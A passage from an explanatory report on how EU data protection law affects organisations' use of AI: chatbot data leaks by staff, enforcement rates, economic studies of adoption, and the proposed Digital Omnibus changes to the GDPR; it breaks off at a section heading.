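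A European company that uses DeepSeek's online service for its customers' data cannot ignore an order as easily as DeepSeek can. It is a data controller with an address, a bank account and a local supervisory authority, so it can be easier to punish. If the company runs DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own machines, the order against the online service does not affect it.

### When staff put personal data into a chatbot

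The best-documented case comes from Australia, where the GDPR does not apply. In March 2025 a contractor at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, a state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT from a programme for flood victims, covering homeowners who had applied to have their houses bought, raised or repaired. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, and held personal information on 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and some health information.

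The agency's monitoring software detected the upload. Identifying its contents took far longer because the contractor had used a personal account and at first handed over the wrong files, according to a report from a parliamentary hearing (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). The responsible minister heard of the breach on 7 July, and the residents heard in October, about seven months after the upload. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify its supervisory authority, and it must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

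The state's privacy commissioner confirmed in IPC NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025) that the authority had reported the incident. An independent review criticised the authority's governance, training and data security. In its own account, the authority mentions no fine and says there is no evidence that a third party gained access to the data, which can only mean a third party other than OpenAI.

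The Dutch city of Eindhoven reported a breach after employees uploaded personal data to public AI tools. The city announced in December 2025 that the uploads included job applicants' CVs and files about young people in care. It had checked only 30 days of traffic, so it could not say how much its staff had uploaded before then. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

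In 2024 the Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had already warned that it had received several such reports. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, describes one from a family doctor's practice, where an employee had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. The AP treats this kind of unauthorised use as a data breach. If the practice had told its staff to use the same chatbot, there might have been no breach to report, although the use could still have been unlawful. Breach statistics can therefore miss unlawful use that an organisation has approved.

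### How rarely a report leads to a fine

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) investigates very few of the breaches that organisations report to it. In 2024 it received 37,839 reports of breaches of any kind, followed up 11,024 of them (29%) more closely and investigated 28, or about one in every 1,350 reports, according to a government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

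In 2025 the number of data breach reports rose to 39,407. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' annual report, *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), names one fine that resulted from a breach investigation that year, on a university of applied sciences. More often an inspector telephones the organisation, asks questions and gives binding advice. The annual report's chapter on AI is about criminals who use AI to write convincing scam emails. Its statistics have no category for chatbots, so leaks like Eindhoven's are probably among the 4,074 reports classed as "other".

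The investigation rate is low partly because of what people report. Letters account for 64% of the 2025 total, and many of those letters went to the wrong address. An insurer that leaked thousands of medical reports could expect much closer attention than these averages suggest. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens admits in a position paper that it hardly gets round to checking an organisation's security before a leak occurs.

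Eindhoven has paid a privacy fine over a separate matter. It was one of ten Dutch councils that secretly compiled files on Muslim communities, including people's religion and political preferences. Dutch News' *10 Dutch councils fined for spying on Muslim communities* (2026) reports fines totalling €250,000, an average of €25,000 per council. A newspaper had exposed the practice in 2021, more than four years before the fines.

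### How common is unapproved use?

Surveys suggest that use outside the rules is very common. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer information, into public AI tools. This figure may overstate misuse of sensitive data, because the question did not distinguish personal data, such as a customer's medical file, from other company information, such as a sales forecast, and some employers may have allowed the use. It may also be too low, because people tend to under-report breaking rules.

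Measurements of what people type into chatbots come mostly from companies that sell monitoring software. One of them, Harmonic Security, examined tens of thousands of prompts that its business customers' staff sent in the last quarter of 2024 and classed 8.5% as containing sensitive data. Almost three quarters of those, or about 6% of all prompts, involved data about customers or employees. At that rate, someone who sends ten prompts a day would disclose such data about three times in a working week. Harmonic has an interest in a high figure, and its definition of "sensitive" is broader than the GDPR's special categories.

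Both sets of figures are about two years old. Since then, more people have started using AI at work, but more employers have also bought business versions, so the unapproved share of use could have risen or fallen.

### Weak enforcement or excess caution?

Fines alone would constrain most organisations very little. An insurer with an annual turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €20 million. Even if every Dutch investigation ended in the maximum fine, which is far too pessimistic, the insurer's expected fine per reported breach would be only about €15,000 at the 2024 rate of investigation. A serious forensic investigation might cost more than that. Courts also sometimes overturn large fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules.

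But the insurer also has to consider consequences that these figures leave out. An authority can order it to stop using a system it has rebuilt a department around. After a leak it may have to hire specialists, write to thousands of claimants and answer their lawyers. The New South Wales agency had to do much of this because of one spreadsheet, and its managers had to explain themselves in parliament.

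The incentives inside an organisation also favour refusal. A data protection officer will probably be blamed for approving a system that later leaks, but is rarely held responsible for the hours staff could have saved with a safe system that was rejected. Vague guidance, such as the EDPB's opinion on AI models, makes this worse because a cautious lawyer can nearly always find a reason to say no. A rule such as "no personal data in any AI tool" is easy to write and goes well beyond what the GDPR requires.

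There is better evidence that enforcement is weak than that the rules stop projects, because authorities count reports and investigations, while a project that lawyers stopped at the first meeting leaves no public record. Both can be true, because they mostly concern different kinds of use. An official project must pass the purchasing department, the security team and an impact assessment, any of which can delay it even if no authority ever looks at it. An employee using a chatbot in another browser tab faces none of these checks.

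### When a ban backfires

Excess caution can therefore increase the amount of data that an organisation loses control of. Suppose the insurer spends nine months deciding whether to approve an assistant for its 500 claims handlers and bans all AI tools in the meantime. If one handler in five ignores the ban and pastes in one medical report a week, about 3,900 reports end up in personal accounts, under consumer terms and outside the insurer's control. With an approved business account, the handlers might send far more reports to a model, but under terms the insurer had chosen.

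A ban deters some people, so whether it increases or reduces the total risk depends on how many obey it and how useful the tool is to them. Blocking software on the office network can stop someone from uploading a spreadsheet with 12,000 rows, but it can't stop a handler from photographing a surgeon's report with a phone and asking a chatbot to summarise it.

Eindhoven blocked public AI websites and directed its staff to Copilot inside the city's own environment, so they still had an AI tool for their work. The New South Wales agency now blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools and has limited manual downloads from its core systems. The download limits work whichever tool an employee prefers, because employees cannot upload the whole list of flood victims if they are unable to export it first.

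## How much do these rules slow automation?

Data protection law probably slows the automation of work with sensitive files, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The best studies measure related things, such as how much data firms store or what developers did when Italy banned ChatGPT. Other factors appear to matter more in whether a firm uses AI at all. In 2025, firms in Denmark were eight times as likely to use it as firms in Romania, even though the GDPR applies in both.

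### Four ways the law can cost time

An insurer that wants to automate claims work may have to keep some data away from the model, review the system before launch, use a more expensive design, and have people check the results.

Keeping data away from the model limits how much of the work it can do. Suppose 70% of the work in the claims department is open to a model that does it ten times faster than a person. Out of every 100 hours of work, 70 shrink to 7 and the other 30 stay as they are. The work now takes 37 hours, so the department is 2.7 times faster, not ten times. If a share *p* of the work is open to a model that is *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

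1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work open to the model | Speed-up if the model is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

The law accounts for only part of the work that the model can't do, since claims handlers also phone witnesses and look at damaged cars. If the model could do 80% of the work without legal limits, and the law reduces this to 70%, then the law raises the time the department needs from 28 to 37 hours for every 100 hours of original work.

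Human checks slow down the part of the work that is open to the model. If checking reduces the model's speed advantage there from tenfold to threefold, the overall speed-up falls from 2.7 times to 1.9 times.

A review before launch delays the time savings from automation only once. If the system would save 1,000 hours a month, a three-month delay for an impact assessment loses 3,000 hours of savings. A rule that keeps a tenth of the suitable files out of the model reduces the savings by only 100 hours a month, but that also adds up to 3,000 hours after two and a half years.

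Expensive designs are hardest on small organisations. If servers for an open-weight model cost $800,000 and last four years, an organisation with 500 claims handlers pays $400 a year per handler, while one with 20 pays $10,000.

### What organisations say

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees about their use of AI. In 2025, 52.7% of firms that had considered AI but did not use it gave concerns about data protection and privacy as a reason, up from 48.8% a year earlier. More (70.3%) cited a lack of expertise, and 53.6% cited unclear legal consequences. These figures come from Eurostat's database, as reported in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.

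The 52.7% covers only firms that had considered AI without using it. These were 11.1% of all firms, so about 6% of all firms cited data protection. Another 20% used AI, and the remaining 69% had neither used nor considered it. If every firm that cited data protection had adopted AI, the share of users would have risen from 20% to about 26%. Some of those firms would probably not have adopted it even without the law, because many of them must also have lacked expertise.

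However, Eurostat asks this question only of firms that use no AI. A bank that uses AI to write advertisements but keeps it away from loan files counts as a user, so the figures leave out its lawyers' objections. Some of the 69% may also have assumed that the law ruled AI out and never looked into it.

Data protection doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in the countries that use AI least, judging by Bulgaria, which had the third-lowest share of users in the EU. Only 4.9% of Bulgarian firms had considered AI, and 47.7% of those cited data protection. That comes to 2.3% of all Bulgarian firms, less than half the EU figure.

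The concern is more common in large firms. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 9.3% of firms with more than 250 employees cited data protection in the 2025 survey. This appears to be a share of all large firms, 55% of which already used AI. If so, about one in five large firms without AI cited data protection, compared with about one in 14 non-users of all sizes. Large firms are more likely to have a lawyer who raises the issue, and more likely to have considered using AI.

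British financial firms rate data protection as a greater constraint on their use of AI than other regulation. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 23% of the 118 firms called data protection and privacy a large constraint, 29% a medium one and 10% a small one. Most complaints were about the burden of the rules, and only 5% of firms mentioned a mismatch between British and foreign rules. But a shortage of skills constrained more firms, with 25% calling it a large constraint, 32% a medium one and 24% a small one. Insurers, which hold a lot of medical data, were the most likely to use AI, at 95%, although only 19 took part.

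The Bank of England held three private discussions in late 2025 with banks and insurers. Several participants said the legal duty to complete impact assessments slowed their deployment of AI. Participants also said new rules on where data must be stored could stop them from using a system in several countries. They described other delays that data protection law causes only partly or not at all. AI suppliers often did not know what a regulated firm needs in a contract. Firms' own risk departments were also cautious, and participants disagreed about whether they were too cautious.

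This is the most direct evidence that reviews delay projects, because these firms were describing their own launches. But the published summary does not give the length of any delay or the number of reviews that found a problem that needed fixing. A two-month assessment also saves the firm some work if it stops a model from mixing up customers' files.

### What firms did after the GDPR

Surveys record opinions, and some come from companies with something to sell. Estimates of the cost of complying with the GDPR range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. One source of these estimates is Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on data protection.

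Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied the monthly usage records of tens of thousands of customers of a global cloud provider from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Two years after it took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing power relative to the American firms.

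The economists estimated that firms can replace data with computing only to a limited extent, since a firm with less data also has less to compute. They calculated that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive for the average firm. But data make up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together, so the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Most firms spend far more on wages, buildings and materials, so total variable costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. These increases add up to €18.1 billion a year.

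Some of the firms might simply have moved their data to their own servers. Demirer and colleagues checked this by looking only at start-ups, which rarely have their own servers, and found similar results. However, they left out multinational companies, and they could see how much data a firm stored but not what the data were for, so they could not distinguish a firm that deleted five copies of an old mailing list from one that deleted useful case files. They also did not account for effects on innovation or the benefits of privacy.

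The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Language models have made old text more useful, so losing the same amount of data could harm a firm more today. An insurer that deleted its closed claims in 2018 has fewer old cases for testing a model, but it also has less sensitive text that an assistant could retrieve by mistake.

Demirer and colleagues found that costs rose less for larger firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the heavier burden on small firms as the most reliable finding in this research. It also cites another study in which the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1%.

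### Hospitals under stricter privacy laws

An older American study, Miller and Tucker's *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008), directly measured how privacy laws affected hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records. In the 2000s, about half of US states had laws that restricted the exchange of electronic health information, as Miller and Tucker explained in a presentation of their work. They found that these laws reduced adoption by 11% in each three-year period, or 24% overall, according to Health Imaging's *State privacy rules reduce EMR sharing by 24%*. The headline refers to sharing, but the 24% is the fall in adoption.

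The study also suggests that privacy laws slowed adoption by making it harder for hospitals to exchange records. In states without such laws, a hospital was 7% more likely to adopt electronic records once a neighbouring hospital had done so and the two could exchange patients' files, the University of Virginia reports. This effect disappeared in states with privacy laws, which fits hospital managers' complaints that the laws made exchange difficult and expensive.

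The 24% figure cannot simply be applied to language models. A model that drafts discharge letters is useful to a hospital even if no other hospital has one. The study is more relevant to a model that summarises a patient's records from several hospitals, because each hospital that withholds its files makes the summary less complete. States also chose their own laws, so the result depends on how well the study accounted for other differences between them.

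### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's supervisory authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. The ban let economists compare software developers in Italy with those in countries where ChatGPT was still available, using data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the paper behind the best-known result in this research with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. The earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT and then recovered.

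*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. In Italy, experienced developers produced about as much overall as before, but did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the ban. The economists attribute this to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers about code, which beginners took a long time to notice.

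Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Developers who lost access also took up new programming languages less often. In this study, beginners lost the most productivity.

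The longer study is better evidence of what an organisation loses while it waits for approval, because software takes more than four days to design, write and test. Both studies may understate the loss, since developers could get around the ban by hiding their location, and GitHub's own AI tool kept working. They also measured public code, which contains little personal data. Both counted actions on a website, so a developer who spent a week on one excellent change would look unproductive.

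*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the ban also made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares. Forecasting a company's profits is closer to the work of a bank or insurer than writing open-source software is, but it too relies mostly on public information.

The ban studies measure the value of a tool that people already used, and the cloud and hospital studies cover older technologies. None measures how much privacy law reduces the adoption of language models. Together, though, they make it plausible that privacy law does reduce adoption, and that it does so more where work depends on sharing personal data between organisations.

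### Why does adoption differ so much under one GDPR?

AI adoption varies widely between EU countries even though the GDPR applies in all of them, which suggests that the GDPR is not the main thing slowing it. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports Eurostat figures for 2025 showing that 42.0% of firms in Denmark used AI, 37.8% in Finland and 35.0% in Sweden, but only 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania. Lefebvre's *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025* (2026) puts France at 18%, close to the EU average of 20%.

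AI adoption can grow quickly under the GDPR. The share of Danish companies using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 59% in 2026, according to official statistics reported in B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). In Germany, the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). Germany is above the EU average even though it adds strict national rules, for example on where health data may be stored.

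This comparison shows that something other than the text of the GDPR causes most of the differences in adoption between EU countries, but it does not show what adoption would be without the GDPR. The law could be holding back every country by the same amount. Danish firms, for example, might have reached 70% adoption without it. The figures also cover all kinds of AI, including systems that often involve no personal data, such as cameras that check products for defects.

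National wealth and firm size also help to explain the pattern, since adoption is higher in richer countries and larger firms. Across the EU, 17% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of those with at least 250. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that smaller firms lagged in every country studied. Firm size is only part of the explanation, because just 26% of Bulgaria's largest firms used AI.

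Use of generative AI also depends on the kind of work people do. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analysed a survey of workers in 35 European countries, including some outside the EU. In every country, people in occupations with more tasks that generative AI can do were more likely to use it, although the result was too imprecise to be statistically significant in Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo. A country with many office workers will therefore have more users than one with many farm and factory workers, even if their laws are identical.

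### Europe compared with the United States

Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do, but comparing surveys can misstate the gap because their questions differ. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Eurostat's headline figure covers AI for any purpose, including marketing and accounting. Comparing the American 7% for early 2025 with the European 20% would wrongly suggest that Europe is far ahead.

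In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) matched survey questions about firms' use of AI in the United States and the EU. They found that 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, compared with 4% of EU firms. They also ran the same survey of workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026. Generative AI was used on the job by 43% of American workers and 32% of workers in the European countries. Americans used it for 5.2% of all working hours, about double the share in Britain and more than triple the share in Germany.

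Even the matched figures for firms are not fully comparable, because the American survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees and the European one does not. A survey's wording can also affect the results more than which side of the Atlantic the respondents are on. A separate survey of senior executives found that 65% of German firms used AI, while Eurostat's figure was 26%.

In the European countries Bick and colleagues studied, the share of workers using AI was on average 10.9 percentage points lower than in the United States. They did not directly test whether privacy law explains this gap, but they did test other explanations. Differences in workers' age, education and occupation, and in the size and industry of their employers, accounted for 6.1 points. Together with whether employers encouraged their staff to use AI, these factors accounted for almost the whole gap.

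Encouragement makes a large difference to whether workers use AI. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. In the United States, 42% of employees received both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

Privacy law could still be one reason why European employers encourage AI less, since a manager will not urge staff to use a tool that the data protection officer has yet to approve. Bick and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and they cannot tell whether legal caution or managers' lack of interest explains the difference. They did find that encouragement is more common where management rewards good performance, which has no obvious connection to privacy law.

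Britain provides a partial check, because it kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and had only just begun to loosen its rules at the time of the survey. There, 36% of workers used generative AI for their job, closer to the American 43% than to the Italian 26%.

### Could privacy rules speed adoption up?

Privacy rules could also help AI to spread. A patient who trusts the law to protect her records may agree to let a model read them. A company that has already listed its data, deleted what it does not need and decided who may open each file has done much of the preparation for using an AI assistant safely. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) similarly argues that the GDPR encourages firms to set up systems for managing information, and allows some uses of data that weaker protection would make impossible.

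A French study, summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), looked at what firms that first adopted AI in 2020 had been doing in 2018. Firms with data security systems were more likely to become adopters, as were firms that trained their staff in technology and collected customer information through their websites. This is consistent with the idea that good data protection prepares a firm for AI. But a well-managed firm is likely to invest in both security and AI, and the study does not show that the law caused either.

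Demirer and colleagues also cite two studies of advertising. One found that the remaining data became more valuable to advertisers on average after the GDPR, and in the other, companies targeted their advertising more effectively. People who object to tracking drop out, and those who remain may be more interested in the offers. But a model trained only on the hospital records of patients who trust it may perform worse for everyone else.

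In the strongest test of the trust argument so far, Miller and Tucker examined whether privacy laws encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records by reassuring patients, or discouraged them by making the records less useful. The second effect was larger, so the laws reduced adoption overall. Trust may still have had some benefit, because the study measured only the net effect. The laws it examined also restricted the exchange of records between hospitals, and a law that gave patients more control without limiting exchange might have had a different result.

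A hospital could test fairly cheaply whether data protection rules help it to use language models. It could ask patients for permission to use an AI scribe to record their consultations, and randomly vary what it tells them about their legal protection. If many more patients agreed when told that the supplier may not keep or reuse the recording, that would be evidence that the rules help.

### Will agents get past these barriers?

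The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, no matter how quickly the models improve. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They argue that the last step depends on how fast people and institutions can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In one of their examples, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their buildings and their work, which took decades.

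Others expect the delay to be much shorter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies struggled to use existing models because they had to build so much around them. An agent that could work like a remote employee would need far less of this, and a company could add it to a team. On this view, adoption could be slow for years and then jump.

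Recent figures partly support both sides. Danish adoption of AI nearly quadrupled in three years, much faster than the adoption of electricity. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only one small task. Bick and colleagues estimate from workers' own reports that AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% in the six European countries. Many firms had therefore started to use AI, but most of their work had changed little. Those surveys ended in February 2026, and agents have become considerably more capable since then.

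The disagreement over privacy rules depends on whether a barrier is work to be done or permission to be obtained. AI agents can do much of the work, such as tracing where data are stored, drafting an impact assessment, removing names from old files, comparing a supplier's contract with the legal requirements and testing whether an assistant respects access rights. If an impact assessment takes three months because two overworked specialists have to write it, an agent could reduce that to a few days, plus the specialists' time to check it.

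An agent cannot consent on behalf of a patient or create a lawful basis where none exists. Where the law requires a person to review a decision, review by a second agent does not meet the requirement. An agent also cannot make a works council or a regulator meet sooner. Agents raise new questions for the people who approve them, too. In the Bank of England's discussions, several participants said that banks' usual way of checking models would not be sustainable as agents spread, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs.

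Agents are therefore likely to shorten reviews and make safe designs cheaper before they reduce the work that the law reserves for people. The remaining limits would then matter more. In the claims department where 70% of the work is open to a model, the work closed to the model takes 30 of the remaining 37 hours. If the model became a hundred times faster than a person, that work would take 30 of the remaining 31. A better model would then help the insurer very little, but it would still gain a great deal from any change that let it use a model for more of the work.

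## Should data protection law be changed to make room for AI?

The GDPR changes now before the EU's legislators would do more for companies that train models than for organisations that use them. The most disputed change would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest for AI, which supervisory authorities already accept. An insurer that wants a model to help with injury claims would probably gain more from less prominent changes to the rules on automated decisions and paperwork. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

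### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, gives the promised saving from the whole package, which also amends the AI Act and the rules on cookies, as €5 billion by 2029. Four of the proposed changes to the GDPR matter most for AI:

- **The definition of personal data.** Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could identify her.
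- **Legitimate interest.** A new Article 88c would confirm that organisations may rely on this lawful basis to develop and operate AI. It would also give people an unconditional right to object.
- **Special category data.** A new exception would cover health data and other special categories that remain in training data or in a model although the organisation does not need them.
- **Automated decisions.** A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

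The Commission's reasoning appears in the recitals, which the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) reproduces with later edits. An organisation weighing its interest against people's rights should consider whether the AI benefits those people and society, for example by detecting discrimination. An organisation relying on the exception for special category data must try to keep such data out and remove any it finds. If removal would mean rebuilding the model, it must instead stop the data from reaching outputs or third parties.

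### The AI clause in the Council

The Council of the EU, where the 27 member states' governments negotiate, must agree on the final text with Parliament. Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026 and Ireland in the second.

Cyprus circulated its first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the draft for dropping the new definition of personal data and the redesign of Article 22.

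The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) gives three reasons for the removal of the AI clause in April. Data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI can rely on legitimate interest, so the clause would add neither value nor legal certainty. A rule for one technology would conflict with the GDPR's principle of technological neutrality, under which the same rules apply whatever technology is used. The unconditional right to object might also be hard to implement technically. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that by late May the Council's draft had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms.

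Several governments wanted more change. At the end of June, Germany and seven other states, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, had a planned agreement taken off the agenda, AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. AAVIT and more than 30 other associations had signed a joint appeal and welcomed the delay. In September, noyb published a leaked Irish draft that restored the AI clause as Article 88bis. On 21 October, the Council adopted its negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position included the clause and left the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged.

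Duffy and Vranken (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, attribute the reversal to lobbying. They quote an email from March in which a Meta lobbyist asked a Danish official about reports that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals. The email shows that Meta was paying close attention, but not that its lobbying changed anyone's vote.

A vote against the Council's position did not necessarily mean opposition to the AI clause. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted no (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Estonia had objected to the AI clause. Germany had pushed hardest for further changes and had proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Austria had called for more ambition and better protection of trade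 secrets (APA-OTS, 2026, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht*).

Parliament's two lead negotiators also disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda". In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament agrees on its position, and any part of the text could still change.

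### What would change for an organisation that uses a model

The table shows the main effects of the Council's texts. The row on automated decisions follows the drafts from the spring.

| Change | Company that trains a general model | Insurer that uses one |
|---|---|---|
| Clause on legitimate interest | Firmer legal ground for training without consent | Confirms a lawful basis it can already use |
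| Exception for leftover special category data | Covers health data that its filters missed | Does not cover a medical report the model needs |
| Article on pseudonymised data | Coded files from others may not be personal data for it | Its cloud supplier still has to follow the GDPR |
| Automated decisions | Little direct effect | May need less human review for some contracts |
| Breach reports | Only for high risks, within 96 hours | The same |

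According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis covers both the development and the operation of AI, so it would apply to the insurer's settlement letters. The insurer's other duties under the GDPR would stay the same. A welfare agency would gain nothing, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks.

The Commission's version could have been stricter for the insurer than current law, because an unconditional right to object could have let the cyclist insist on a letter written without the model. The Council's text refers instead to the ordinary right in Article 21, which requires her to give reasons. Cornelißen reads the text as applying this right to all AI processing, whatever the lawful basis. If that is correct, the driver would gain a right to object that he lacks today, because the insurer handles his own accident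 claim on the basis of his contract. noyb disagrees and reads the reference to Article 21 as restating existing law.

The exception for leftover special category data matters to the insurer mainly if it fine-tunes a model. If it uses software to remove diagnoses from 20,000 old letters and the software misses some, the exception might cover those, as long as the insurer deletes any it finds. But Cornelißen explains that the exception does not cover data that an organisation collected deliberately. The insurer collected the diagnoses deliberately, but to handle claims, not to train a model, so it could not be sure that the exception applied.

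Under the Council's new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, coded claim files would not be personal data for a university that cannot identify anyone from them, but would become personal data again if the university passed them to someone who could. Companies that process data on a controller's behalf would always remain under the GDPR, which matches the EDPB's current view. The Commission's broader definition might have given a supplier grounds to argue that coded prompts were not personal data in its hands.

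The change to automated decisions could save users more labour than the AI clause. The spring drafts kept Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, but under a recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without full automation. This would weaken the main objection to rejecting job applicants automatically, which is that a recruiter could read the applications. However, a recital cannot override the article, and rejected applicants could still demand human intervention.

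Other changes would reduce paperwork. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) explains the June draft, which included a common template for impact assessments and one EU list of high-risk processing to replace 27 national lists. An insurer working in several countries could then write one assessment instead of adapting it to each authority's form.

Organisations must currently report a breach unless it is unlikely to pose any risk. The Council's text would raise this threshold. If a claims handler pasted one mildly sensitive letter into a personal account, the organisation might not have to report it, and the authority might never find out. But authorities would have fewer reports of misaddressed letters to sort through and more time for serious leaks.

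### Does the AI clause add anything?

Supervisory authorities already accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for using and training AI. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping accept it for collecting training data if the company passes the usual three-step test. On 10 November, three weeks after the Council's vote, the EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidelines on legitimate interest, which keep all three steps.

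According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis leaves the balancing test in place because it refers to the existing rule in Article 6. The clause would therefore settle only whether the insurer's interest is legitimate, which is the easiest step for the insurer.

A clause in the GDPR would still have some value, because the EDPB's guidance does not bind courts. A court could decide next year that training on people's public posts requires their consent, which would be a serious problem for a company that had spent billions on a model. The clause would make such a ruling much less likely. The insurer would benefit indirectly, because an authority would be less likely to order the insurer's supplier to withdraw the model.

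The clause might also do more than its supporters intend. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' union federation ETUCE, warns that it could create a presumption that AI processing is valuable to society, which would tilt the balancing test against students and staff. In June, the Cypriot presidency similarly warned that AI-specific wording could prejudge the test. The concern is reasonable, because courts tend to assume that legislators add a provision to change something.

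### The case for legal certainty

Supporters of reform argue that businesses need clear rules, and the EDPB's case-by-case opinion on AI models gives a small firm without a lawyer little to rely on. The Swedish business federation's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* calls the Council's retreat from the Commission's plans to simplify GDPR rules a step in completely the wrong direction. Salla adds that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

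These arguments are stronger for training than for use. A general rule can settle whether a developer may train on millions of people's data at all, but whether an insurer's own design is acceptable depends on its details. Not all business lawyers think the Commission's wording would help. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, cites Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison Foerster, who thinks the proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve.

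Many of the people who would apply the new rules are unconvinced too. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services oppose letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. But organisations can already do this under legitimate interest, so some respondents may have unknowingly opposed the current law.

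### The case against weakening protection

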